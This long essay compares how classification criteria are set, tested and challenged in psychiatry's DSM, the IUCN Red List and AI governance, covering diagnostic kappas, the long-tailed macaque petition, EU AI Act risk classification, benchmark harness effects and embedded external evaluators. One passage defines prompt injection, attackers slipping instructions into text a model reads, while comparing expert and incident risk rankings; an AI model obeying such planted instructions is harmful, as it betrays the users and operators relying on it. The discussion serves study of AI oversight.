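In January 2012, a year before the results of the DSM-5 field trials appeared, the statistician Helena Kraemer and others working on the trials wrote that they thought a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 was a realistic goal for a psychiatric diagnosis and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. Robert Spitzer, who had led the work on DSM-III, objected. He and two colleagues noted in a letter that psychiatric researchers had long considered anything below 0.4 poor (Spitzer, Williams and Endicott, 2012, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*). In the DSM-III trial, the overall kappa for patients who had two separate interviews was 0.66, and Spitzer's team had called only figures above 0.7 "good".

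Kraemer's group had defended its standards by comparing psychiatry with the rest of medicine. Doctors who check for anaemia by looking at the lining of the eyelid agree with a kappa of 0.36 to 0.60, and doctors examining children's skin infections have a kappa of only about 0.4. Spitzer and his colleagues replied that the skin study's own researchers had called this agreement poor.

Kraemer's side answered that high kappas had been easier to get in the DSM-III trial. Its clinicians chose which patients to assess, and the organisers trusted them to report every result and not to compare notes. Both arrangements tend to raise kappa. The samples were also small. Four diagnoses had a perfect kappa of 1.00, each from three patients or fewer, and only three diagnoses had at least 25 cases. According to Regier and colleagues, high kappas were even easier to get in the DSM-IV trials, which used carefully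 selected patients and highly trained interviewers. Often two clinicians watched the same videotape, so a patient couldn't tell them different things.

This is a good explanation of why the numbers fell. Agreement about depression in ordinary clinics was probably never as high as the earlier trials suggested. But the explanation doesn't show that 0.28 is good enough for a patient whose treatment depends on the label, and neither does a doctor's poor performance on skin infections. Kraemer's group and Spitzer's were arguing about where to put a threshold, and they had no formula for it, just as Spitzer had none when he settled on five symptoms of depression. The published report used a harsher word than Kraemer's group had, calling the band from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable", and suggested that a single interview may not be enough for some diagnoses.

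### Consistent labels for unlike cases

If clinicians can't agree on who has a disorder, the people with that label are unlikely to share a cause or respond to the same drug. But they may not, even when clinicians agree. Regier and colleagues give the example of fever. Two nurses with thermometers will agree almost perfectly about who has a fever, but their list will include people with flu, malaria and infected wounds.

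Psychiatrists have used much the same checks on validity since 1970, when Eli Robins and Samuel Guze of Washington University proposed them. A valid diagnosis should identify a disorder that is clearly distinct from others, runs in families and follows a similar course in different patients, and laboratory findings should eventually support it. Later versions add that patients should respond similarly to treatment. The checks can give conflicting results, and few psychiatric diagnoses pass them all.

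In *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (2010), Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), argued that the DSM had made this harder to correct. The article is about *reification*, which means treating a category people created for convenience as if it existed in nature. DSM-III was meant to be a common language that could be improved later. But grant reviewers and journals came to expect studies of patients with a DSM diagnosis, and drug companies sought approval to treat DSM disorders, so scientists collected most of their evidence about the groups already in the manual.

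Suppose the same fault in sleep regulation affects a third of people diagnosed with depression and a third of those diagnosed with anxiety. A researcher who recruits only patients with depression won't find the fault in those with anxiety, and so won't collect the evidence that could have shown the categories to be wrong.

Hyman's argument is persuasive about research that starts from a single diagnosis, but using shared criteria has also revealed faults in them. DSM-III let a more serious diagnosis such as schizophrenia override less serious ones, which hid how often disorders occur together. A large American survey that used its criteria found that this rule discarded a good deal of useful information, and later editions dropped much of the rule.

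In 2009 NIMH began the Research Domain Criteria, a programme that starts from basic functions, such as fear, reward, memory and sleep. Researchers study each function at several levels, from genes and brain circuits to behaviour and what people report about themselves. A study might recruit everyone at a clinic who has trouble feeling pleasure, whatever their diagnosis. In April 2013, a few weeks before DSM-5 appeared, NIMH's director, Thomas Insel, announced that the institute would steer its research away from DSM categories because they lacked validity. Two weeks later he and the association's incoming president, Jeffrey Lieberman, said in a joint statement that the manual was still among the best guides available for diagnosing patients.

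The programme remains a framework for research and has not produced a manual that a clinician or an insurer could use. Insel had warned that the data for a new system of diagnosis didn't yet exist. American clinicians still diagnose from the DSM. Hyman was probably right that refining the old criteria would not make them valid, but nobody has found a better set.

### Testing the Red List without waiting for extinctions

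Biologists have an advantage over psychiatrists in testing their criteria, because everyone accepts that a species that died out was in danger. But watching which listed species disappear is a poor test. If IUCN lists the grey-backed petrel as Endangered, a government may pay to clear the rats off its islands. If the petrel then survives, nobody can tell whether the listing was mistaken or saved the bird. Akçakaya and colleagues accept that a threatened species' survival can't refute its listing, so evidence that the criteria are accurate has to come from elsewhere.

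Some evidence of accuracy comes from past extinctions. One team took pairs of related species in which one had died out and the other had survived. Assessors applied the Red List criteria to data that predated both the extinction and the first Red List, so no listing could have changed the outcome. They put the extinct species in high-threat categories and the survivors in low ones. Including survivors was important because a system that called everything threatened would also have caught every species that died out.

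The same experiment found large differences between assessors, who interpreted the same evidence differently when estimating figures for the criteria. The psychiatrists' principle that validity requires reliability needs some care, because a group of assessors can sort species well overall while its members often disagree about a particular one. This is more reassuring for someone using the list to follow thousands of species than for someone deciding the fate of a single wetland.

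Another study tested the criteria on the passenger pigeon, a North American bird that was once extremely common. The criteria would have classified it as threatened long before it died out in the wild at the end of the nineteenth century. Such tests work only for species that were well recorded at the time, which excludes most beetles and fungi.

Researchers can also test the criteria on simulated species. They simulate a population's births, deaths and bad years, work out its Red List category early in the simulation, and then continue the simulation to see whether the population dies out. In these studies, the criteria classified populations as threatened long before they died out. Criterion A, which measures decline, also held up when the data were very uncertain. The main weakness is that the simulations and the criteria both rely on modern theories of how populations grow and shrink.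 If a theory left out something important, such as a disease that suddenly jumps between species, both might fail to account for it.

The Red List also agrees fairly well with other ways of judging extinction risk and with scientific assessments of fish stocks. Akçakaya and colleagues don't treat this as proof, since two methods can make the same mistake. They conclude that no other system for classifying extinction risk has as much scientific support. Nearly all of these researchers belong to IUCN's Species Survival Commission or work for IUCN, so readers may want to discount their conclusion a little. But the comparison of extinct and surviving species could have contradicted the Red List's classifications, and it didn't.

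### Sorting products under the AI Act

Besides its rules for general-purpose models, the European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems (roughly, products) by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools and some machine safety parts. For others, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The rest face almost no new rules.

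For appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), researchers applied drafts of the EU law to a sample of AI systems. They classed 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40 percent, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent.

In a later study based on the final text of the law, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, researchers at the appliedAI Institute for Europe could not classify 69 of 628 German startups, or 11 percent. Some of the uncertainty came from missing facts. A program that predicts battery faults might be high-risk if it performs a safety function, but the company's website didn't make clear whether it does. Shift-planning tools were also hard to classify, because they might be low-risk if they go by the expected number of customers and high-risk if they go by the characteristics of individual employees.

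The samples and methods differed, so the fall from 40 to 11 percent doesn't show that the law became that much clearer. Of the startups the researchers could classify, 25.4 percent were high-risk, well above the 5 to 15 percent the European Commission forecast in 2021. But the Commission's forecast was about applications, while the study classified each startup by its riskiest product, which raises the share.

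In the study, five AI models voted on each product's category, and two experienced reviewers then checked the result. The reviewers' final category matched the software's for 89.6 percent of startups. The mismatches were mostly in one direction, with the software putting 49 startups in the high-risk category that the reviewers judged to be low-risk. The 89.6 percent figure may overstate agreement, because the reviewers had already seen the software's answer and people often go along with a plausible suggestion. In the DSM-5 trials, neither clinician knew what the other had decided.

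People who classify their own products have trouble with the wording. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 78 employees of one very large company classify AI systems under the Act using an online questionnaire. Of the 67 who used the finished version, 21 had difficulty with particular questions, most often with whether another European law already required an outside inspection of the product. In an earlier round, participants struggled with "safety component" and even with "AI system". Several answered the questions about banned uses based on how somebody might misuse the product, although the law's criterion is its intended use. Each person classified a different system, so the study can't show how often two people would have agreed.

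Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues came closer to measuring that. Their five experts read about the same two systems and gave their own view of each one's category. All five called a program that ranks job applicants high-risk. They disagreed about a program that outlines organs in medical scans and estimates facts about the patient's body. Three called it high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it and one couldn't tell, so only three of the ten possible pairs of experts agreed. The researchers had picked this program because the fact that decided its category was open to dispute. The experts weren't lawyers, and two systems are far too few to calculate a meaningful kappa.

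People seem to agree more easily when they only have to interpret the law's text than when they have to apply it to a product. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements into three types with a kappa of 0.69, which would count as very good in the DSM-5 trials. According to *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), the boundary between the two lowest categories is unclear, so a few keywords in a product's description can decide its category.

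To help, the Commission has drafted guidelines on high-risk systems that include examples from various sectors. It invited comments on them until 23 June 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). Examples may help more than definitions, since many participants in Schnitzer and colleagues' study looked for them. Researchers could test this by giving the same fifty varied products to several independent classifiers, with and without the guidelines, and comparing their kappas. Companies could test their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities just as easily, by giving the same test results to two teams that don't confer.

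### One model, two scores

Applying a capability threshold requires a test score, and the same model can get very different scores depending on how it is tested. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in two setups. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other setup used an adapter for OpenAI's own features, which kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long sessions. ARC Prize also varied how much effort Astra put into reasoning.

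| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent with the adapter. It did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. Effort made a large difference in the standard setup and almost none with the adapter.

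An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed the same effect as Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that it scored 13.3 percent on the public version of the games with the official setup and 38.3 percent when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra showed an effect in the same direction.

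ARC Prize thinks the two setups measure different things. The standard one compares models from different companies on equal terms, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. Mixing them produces misleading comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Astra had used the adapter. In the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7 percent to Sol's 7.8, which is still a large improvement.

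If a rule set the threshold for some label at 80 percent, the choice of setup would decide whether Astra received it. For a dangerous capability, the higher score is usually the relevant one, because a criminal would use the best tools available. The choice is harder for general intelligence. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, while someone who cares only about what the system can do might see no reason to take its memory away. Rule-makers who name a test should therefore also specify its conditions, as the designers of the DSM-5 trials did when they fixed the time between interviews.

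### What could prove an AI label wrong

People can check some AI labels against outcomes. When testers reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a browser, engineers could run the attack to see whether it worked. A working attack shows that the model has the ability, but researchers need records of real attacks to learn how much damage it would do in the hands of criminals.

OWASP, a nonprofit that studies software security, ranks the main security risks in applications that use language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares experts' ranking with one built from recorded incidents and finds weak agreement. A version of kappa that treats near misses leniently was 0.20, with a plausible range from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance. Experts put prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions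 into text that the model reads, in first place, but it came twelfth in the incidents. Misinformation was second in the incidents, though experts ranked it thirteenth.

The experts may still be right. Incident records leave out attacks that nobody noticed or reported, and experts may be warning about attacks that aren't common yet. Even so, people can use records like these to find out over the years whose ranking was more accurate.

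The AI Act's high-risk category could also be tested against outcomes. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) traces the category to an abstract assessment, in which lawmakers judged whole kinds of use in advance rather than the harm particular products had done. Researchers could still count how often hiring programs turn down qualified applicants because of their sex or age, and compare that with the errors of products outside the category. The results would be easiest to interpret before December 2027, when the duties for most high-risk systems start to apply under an agreement reached in May 2026. Once companies have to fix their products, a low rate of harm, as with the petrel's survival, could mean either that the risk was never high or that the protections worked.

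The thresholds for biological weapons face this difficulty most severely. If a company restricts a model and no attack follows, the restriction may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous. Most of the methods biologists used to get around the problem are unavailable here. Nobody can compare models that led to a catastrophe with similar ones that didn't, because there have been no such catastrophes. Trials in which volunteers grow a harmless virus are the closest equivalent to the biologists' simulated species, but both only approximate real cases.

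"Mental disorder" has no single outcome like extinction to check diagnoses against, but psychiatrists can at least see whether patients with the same diagnosis recover on the same treatment. Criteria for "general intelligence" are harder to check. Economists could test whether machines meet OpenAI's economic definition. But even if the machines met it, Joscha Bach, who cares about how efficiently a system learns, could accept all the economists' figures and still deny that the machines were truly intelligent. No later event would show that he was mistaken.

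## Who applies the criteria and who can challenge the result

Biologists can read the same evidence and put a species in different Red List categories, and clinicians often disagree about whether a patient is depressed, but someone's answer still goes on the record. IUCN, the American Psychiatric Association and the AI companies differ greatly in whom they trust to give that answer and in what people can do if they think it is wrong.

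### From the assessor to the published list

IUCN has made BirdLife International the Red List Authority for all birds, so if the grey-backed petrel existed, BirdLife would be in charge of its listing. For most other species the authority is a group of specialists, such as the Cat Specialist Group for cats.

IUCN (2016) divides the work among four roles in its rules of procedure for 2017 to 2020. The ornithologists who counted the petrels are *contributors*. *Assessors* compare the counts with the criteria, choose a category and write down the evidence for it. At least one *reviewer*, who cannot have been a contributor or an assessor for that species, must agree that the written evidence supports the category. Staff at the Red List Unit in Cambridge then check a sample of the assessments, report any mistakes and publish the results with their supporting information.

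In a companion guide, IUCN (2016) asks for a reviewer who knows the assessment process well enough to tell whether the assessors have interpreted the data consistently and handled the uncertainty properly. The reviewer doesn't need to know much about the species being assessed. This makes sense because the system is least reliable when assessors interpret the evidence. But the reviewer may belong to the same group of specialists as the assessors, and at a workshop may advise them while they are still working. Reviewers must sign a declaration of conflicts of interest, a rule IUCN (2022) kept in its terms for 2021 to 2025.

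Publishing the evidence probably matters as much as the review. IUCN listed the hawksbill turtle as Critically Endangered in 1996, and the next year the CITES countries rejected a Cuban proposal to trade in hawksbill shell. According to Rhodin and Pritchard (1999), the biologist Nicholas Mrosovsky then accused the turtle specialists of keeping their evidence secret and said IUCN should call the species Data Deficient. Critics had little to check for three years after the listing, until Meylan and Donnelly (1999) set out the evidence in 25 pages in *Status Justification for Listing the Hawksbill Turtle*. The turtle has kept its category.

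### Objecting to a listing

Anyone may object to a current listing, including a government or a mining company. The Red List Unit first puts the objector in touch with the assessors. If they can't agree, the objector may file a formal petition of no more than two pages. Petitions must concern the criteria and the evidence, and IUCN won't change a listing for political, emotional or economic reasons.

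| Stage of a petition under the 2016 rules | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The Red List Unit checks with a committee that the petition concerns the criteria | One month |
| The petitioner and the assessors try to agree | Four months |
| Each side writes up to eight pages for the committee | Four months |
| Each side may add one page after reading the other's case | Three weeks |
| The committee consults reviewers and rules | Four months |

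IUCN's Standards and Petitions Committee rules on petitions, and other IUCN bodies and staff may not intervene in their substance. The committee publishes its reasons, both sides' arguments and the reviewers' anonymized comments. It won't hear a second petition about the same species unless there is new information, and the rules don't provide for an appeal on the merits. According to IUCN's *What's New*, a new version of the procedure appeared in June 2024.

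The committee also writes the guidelines that assessors follow. In 2023 it revised the guidelines and ruled on one petition (IUCN 2024). Having one body do both jobs keeps the rulings consistent with the guidelines, but it disadvantages a petitioner who thinks the guidelines get the criteria wrong, because the committee wrote them.

### A petition about laboratory monkeys

The long-tailed macaque is a Southeast Asian monkey that does well in farmland and towns, and laboratories use it to test drugs. According to Mongabay's *US declines to protect endangered monkeys used in medical research* (2026), the United States imports more than 30,000 a year. In July 2022 IUCN moved the species from Vulnerable to Endangered because its assessors projected the population would fall by at least half over the next three generations.

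The National Association for Biomedical Research (NABR), an American group representing institutions that experiment on animals, petitioned against the change in September 2023 and sent a longer version the following year. The Foundation for Biomedical Research's *IUCN Standards and Petitions Committee Accepts NABR’s Petition* reports that NABR called the scientific case "biased". Under IUCN's rules, NABR had to argue that the evidence didn't support the category, and couldn't argue that medicine needs the monkeys.

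The committee ruled on 24 June 2024, and its published ruling (IUCN 2024) addresses each argument in turn. The assessors had used a generation length of about 14 years, based partly on records that included captive animals, which may live longer. The petitioners calculated 9 years, and the committee settled on 10, relying on a study of wild macaques.

Both sides had also misread counts made between 2010 and 2020 in a protected area in Cambodia. The assessors apparently compared the first count with the last and found a fall of 50 percent. The committee said the counts varied too much for that comparison, and a curve fitted to all of them gave a fall of just under 30 percent.

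A population that loses 30 percent every ten years keeps 0.7³, or about 34 percent, of its numbers after thirty years, a loss of about 66 percent. At the same rate, it would lose about 62 percent over three generations by the petitioners' estimate of generation length and 78 percent by the assessors'. All three losses fall in the Endangered range, so the dispute over generation length did not change the category, at least at this site.

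The petitioners pointed out that the researchers who analysed the counts had called the population stable. Those researchers had repeated their analysis on many variants of the data and found a decline in 71 percent of the repeats, but they required 95 percent before reporting a trend. The committee replied that scientists use the 95 percent standard mainly to avoid reporting declines that aren't real, while a conservation body must also avoid missing real ones. It thought 71 percent was enough for a "suspected" decline, the weakest of IUCN's grades of evidence.

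This was the least technical part of the ruling. Two people could accept every count and still disagree about whether 71 percent is enough, depending on how much they fear each kind of mistake. IUCN had already settled this by telling assessors to be precautionary but realistic, and a petitioner has to accept that instruction.

The weakest part was the step from one Cambodian site to the whole of Southeast Asia, which relied on sensible inferences rather than counts. The committee reasoned that the site was unusually well guarded, so macaques elsewhere were probably doing no better. It also accepted evidence that macaques are easier to see near people but live there at lower densities.

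The committee concluded that the evidence for listing the macaque as Endangered seemed adequate. It still ordered a new assessment within eight months, because the old one was badly organised and used emotive words such as "insidious" and "ominous". If the assessors did not deliver it, the macaque would return to its previous category. In the meantime it stayed Endangered, with a note that the listing was under petition.

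The new assessment, which the committee had reviewed and approved, appeared in October 2025 and still listed the long-tailed macaque as Endangered. Aarhus University's *Research contributes to updating the IUCN Red List for the long-tailed macaque* explains that the assessors now inferred a population decline of 50 to 70 percent over the past thirty years, instead of only projecting one. NABR had welcomed the 2024 ruling, but NABR (2025) accused IUCN of giving in to animal activists.

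Both sides had a stake in the outcome. *IUCN Petition Ruling and More* (2024), by The Long-Tailed Macaque Project, which had contributed to the 2022 assessment, lists funding from the animal rights group PETA for later population surveys. NABR's press release mentions a separate petition alleging conflicts of interest among the assessors, though NABR adds that it is unclear whether any exist. The procedure didn't need either side to be neutral, because both had to submit their evidence to a third party that could check it. But it took two years, and a mistaken label would have stayed in place during that time.

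### Who writes the psychiatric manual

A species has one shared listing, but thousands of clinicians separately diagnose millions of patients. The American Psychiatric Association therefore sets only the criteria. For DSM-5, thirteen specialist work groups drafted them, a task force coordinated the drafts, and separate committees examined the scientific evidence and the effects on patients. The public could comment online in three rounds. The association's Assembly, which represents its members, approved the result, and the board of trustees gave final approval in December 2012.

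Since then, anyone has been able to send the association a proposal to change the criteria, with evidence. But the association doesn't hear appeals from patients. An American who thinks her diagnosis is wrong can see another clinician, or challenge an insurer that refuses to pay. She can also ask the clinic to correct her record and, if it refuses, have a statement of disagreement added.

### The decision of 1973

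The first two editions of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual, in 1952 and 1968, classed homosexuality as a sexual deviation. Psychiatrists who defended this relied heavily on evidence from their own patients. In 1962 the psychoanalyst Irving Bieber and his colleagues published a study of 106 homosexual men in analysis, and traced their sexuality largely to domineering mothers and distant fathers. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker had already made a fairer comparison in 1957. She gave personality tests to 30 homosexual and 30 heterosexual men, none of them in therapy, and showed the results to experts without saying which were which. The experts couldn't tell the groups apart, and rated them equally well adjusted.

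Evelyn Hooker's study of gay men's psychological adjustment had been in print for eleven years when the 1968 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual again classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. The people it described had no seat on the manual's committee and no way to petition it. Activists began disrupting the association's annual meetings in 1970. At the 1971 meeting, Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the American government had dismissed for being gay, seized the microphone. The next year a psychiatrist named John Fryer spoke there in a mask and wig, through a device that distorted his voice, because he expected to lose his job if colleagues learned that he was gay.

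Robert Spitzer, then a junior member of the association's committee on nomenclature, met the activist Ronald Gold at another meeting that protesters had interrupted. He arranged for activists to present their case to the committee in February 1973. Spitzer asked what nearly all the conditions in the manual had in common, and arrived at his test of distress or impairment. Many gay men and women were content and did well at work and with friends, so by this test homosexuality in itself was not a disorder.

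Spitzer was careful not to say that homosexuality was as desirable as heterosexuality. He also proposed a new diagnosis, "sexual orientation disturbance", for people who were unhappy about being gay or wanted to change. This let psychiatrists continue treating such patients.

The trustees accepted the proposal on 15 December 1973 by thirteen votes to none, with two abstentions. Bieber and another analyst, Charles Socarides, objected that the association had put politics ahead of science, and their side gathered enough signatures to force a vote of all members. In April 1974, 5,854 members voted to uphold the decision and 3,810 to overturn it. Leading members had signed a letter asking colleagues to support the trustees. The letter didn't mention that the National Gay Task Force had helped write it and paid for the mailing.

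Many critics thought the vote exposed a weakness in psychiatric diagnosis. Doctors don't vote on whether tuberculosis is a disease, so if members could vote homosexuality out of the manual, prejudice had presumably put it there, and the other diagnoses might be no sounder. Both people who wanted to keep the diagnosis and people who distrusted all psychiatric diagnosis made this argument. A 1977 survey gives the argument some support, since it suggests the manual changed faster than psychiatrists' opinions did. Of the first 2,500 psychiatrists to reply, 69 percent said that homosexuality was usually a pathological adaptation.

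Others see the episode as a procedure correcting a wrong, and the evidence for this view is better. Hooker's findings didn't depend on the protests, and neither did Spitzer's test, which he also applied to the rest of the manual. The members were voting on what their association should publish more than on a fact about gay people, and astronomers did the same with Pluto. Politics determined when the committee listened and who was in the room. Politics also explains the new diagnosis, a compromise that survived under another name until 1987, when the association dropped it partly because clinicians hardly used it.

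A petition procedure like IUCN's would not have helped gay activists much, because petitioners must accept the criteria and show that somebody misapplied them. The activists were challenging the idea of disorder behind the criteria, so they needed a way to reach the people who write the diagnostic manual.

### Money on the panels

Later critics worried less about protesters than about drug companies, which can sell more of a drug if more people qualify for the diagnosis it treats. In 2006 Lisa Cosgrove and her colleagues found that 95 of the 170 people who had served on panels for DSM-IV and its revision, or 56 percent, had financial ties to the industry. These included every member of the panels for mood disorders and for schizophrenia.

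For DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association required panel members to disclose their ties to industry. While they served, they could take up to $10,000 a year from industry and hold up to $50,000 in shares, excluding unrestricted research grants. Lisa Cosgrove and Sheldon Krimsky reported in 2012 that 69 percent of the task force still had ties. In 2024, another team that included Cosgrove used a government payments database to check 92 American doctors who had worked on DSM-5-TR, and found that companies had paid 55 of them a total of $14.2 million, mostly for research.

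A payment doesn't prove that a psychiatrist changed a criterion to please the payer. Companies and the association both seek out the leading experts on depression, and a panel without any ties might know less about the drugs. But influence is hard to rule out, because work groups reach their decisions by discussion and nobody can repeat the discussion without the payments to compare the results. Disclosure at least lets readers know where to look for possible influence.

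### Companies that judge themselves

A member of a DSM panel may have taken fees from a company that gains from a wider diagnosis. In AI, the company with a stake in the result usually applies the label itself. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an internal advisory group reviews the test results and recommends whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company's leaders then decide, and its board can reverse their decision. OpenAI also invites outside laboratories to test its models, but describes their work as a supplement to its own evaluations.

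A company has good reasons to judge its own models, since it knows them best and can act within hours. But IUCN doesn't let its assessors approve their own work, even though they know their species best.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission, rather than the developer, decides whether an AI model is designated as posing systemic risk. A developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk when it reports passing the training threshold, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

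A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and only with new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, whereas IUCN has the final say on its own rulings.

The Act gives outsiders much less. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but it need not publish the reasons it gives each developer. Businesses that build products on a model may complain that its developer has broken the rules. A citizen who thinks the Commission was wrong to leave a model off the list would probably fail in court, because a person can usually challenge such a decision only if it affects them directly and individually.

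### Evaluators inside the building

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a six-person team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team received equipment, a workspace and the use of Anthropic's internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, though it can require narrow redactions of sensitive material. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

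An evaluator who sees only the finished model can miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face in July, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, but its point about timing is sound.

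OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI says that each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but notes that the terms fall short of Anthropic's employee-level access, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match.

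Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank supervisor has legal powers and the bank can't ask her to leave. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit.

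Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the right to publish without a veto answers part of the complaint. If METR found that Anthropic had misjudged a threshold, it could say so publicly, which would hurt the company, but Anthropic would still make the decision. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic writes that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. It adds that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

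### Reasons, and a way to object

The older bodies publish the supporting evidence for a species and reviews of the research for a diagnosis. AI companies often publish their reasons too. OpenAI explained at length why it treated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, and Anthropic gave its reasons for protecting Claude Opus 4. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new frontier model. The summary may be too short for an outsider to check, and a company can leave out trade secrets.

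Some outside reviews are also published. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers the dangers of automating research. It read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its published review, METR tried to mark the conclusions that rely on this private evidence. An IUCN reviewer does similar work, but a Red List category can't be published until a reviewer agrees.

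The larger gap is that no outsider can make a company reconsider a label. Even the expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed on could have acted only after OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI.

Suppose a university virologist tests a newly released model and becomes convinced that it can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, although its developer has concluded that it can't. She can write to the company, which may or may not reply, or tell METR, if METR works with that company. California lets the public report safety incidents, but she is disputing a judgement, and no incident has occurred. In Europe she could raise the matter with the scientific panel, which may alert the Commission but doesn't have to. By contrast, if she were disputing a monkey species' category on the Red List, she could send two pages to the Red List Unit and expect a reply within a month.

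## Revising criteria without losing comparability

In 1996, a fish species whose numbers had fallen by 25 percent over three generations qualified as Vulnerable on the Red List. In 2001, IUCN raised the minimum decline from 20 to 30 percent, so a species with the same decline no longer qualified. Anyone who counted threatened species before and after the change would have seen an apparent improvement caused only by the new threshold.

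Fixed criteria would keep records comparable over time, but they become outdated. An unrevised DSM would still class homosexuality as a sexual deviation, and a fixed compute threshold misses more dangerous models as developers learn to train them with less compute. Institutions therefore have to revise their criteria, and some have found ways to do so without losing track of what changed in the world.

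### Drafts, fish and the revision of 2001

From 1991, IUCN's specialists published a series of drafts of the numerical criteria, and people started classifying species with each of them. According to IUCN, this caused some confusion. A reader who saw the label "Susceptible" had to know which draft it came from, because a later draft merged that category into Vulnerable. IUCN numbered the versions to fix this.

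| Version | Year | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1991 | First numerical criteria, mainly for large vertebrates |
| 2.0 | 1992 | Criteria for all organisms, and categories for species not under threat |
| 2.1 | 1993 | Revised details and fuller explanations |
| 2.2 | 1994 | Susceptible merged into Vulnerable, with more stress on precaution |
| 2.3 | 1994 | The version the IUCN Council adopted |
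| 3.0 | 1999 | Proposals from a review of the criteria |
| 3.1 | 2001 | The current standard |

The review followed a dispute over the 1996 list, which classed Atlantic cod, Atlantic halibut and southern bluefin tuna as threatened because their numbers had dropped steeply. Dulvy, Jennings and colleagues (2005) recount the objections in *Comparison of threat and exploitation status in North-East Atlantic marine populations*. Critics pointed out that well-run fisheries reduce their stocks on purpose, and they thought the criteria overestimated the danger to fish that are still abundant. The tuna was listed as Critically Endangered, yet researchers who modelled its population concluded that it was unlikely to die out within three to five generations.

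The same model gave the tuna a 50 to 96 percent chance of falling to 500 adults within a century, which would still worry a conservationist. Mace and Hudson (1999), in *Attitudes toward Sustainability and Extinction*, thought the dispute had exposed a basic difference between two professions. Fishery managers use detailed models of a few well-studied stocks and aim for high yields, while conservation biologists try to prevent extinctions and have to judge a huge variety of species on little data.

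In October 1996 IUCN's members voted to speed up the review. Their resolution, IUCN's *Species Survival Commission* (1996), asked for special attention to marine fish, species under active management and the periods over which assessors measure declines. The fish already on the list kept their threat categories during the review, but the resolution urged IUCN to warn readers that the criteria might not suit some of them.

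Baker, Hewitt and colleagues (2002) summarise the results of the review in *Report on the Implications of the IUCN Listing Criteria for CMS*. The reviewers judged the thresholds for decline too low and raised them, most of all for Vulnerable. They set even higher thresholds, of 50, 70 and 90 percent, for species whose decline had stopped. They also reworded the rule for species confined to tiny areas, because assessors had been applying its numbers too literally and listing plants and animals that were locally plentiful and in no particular danger.

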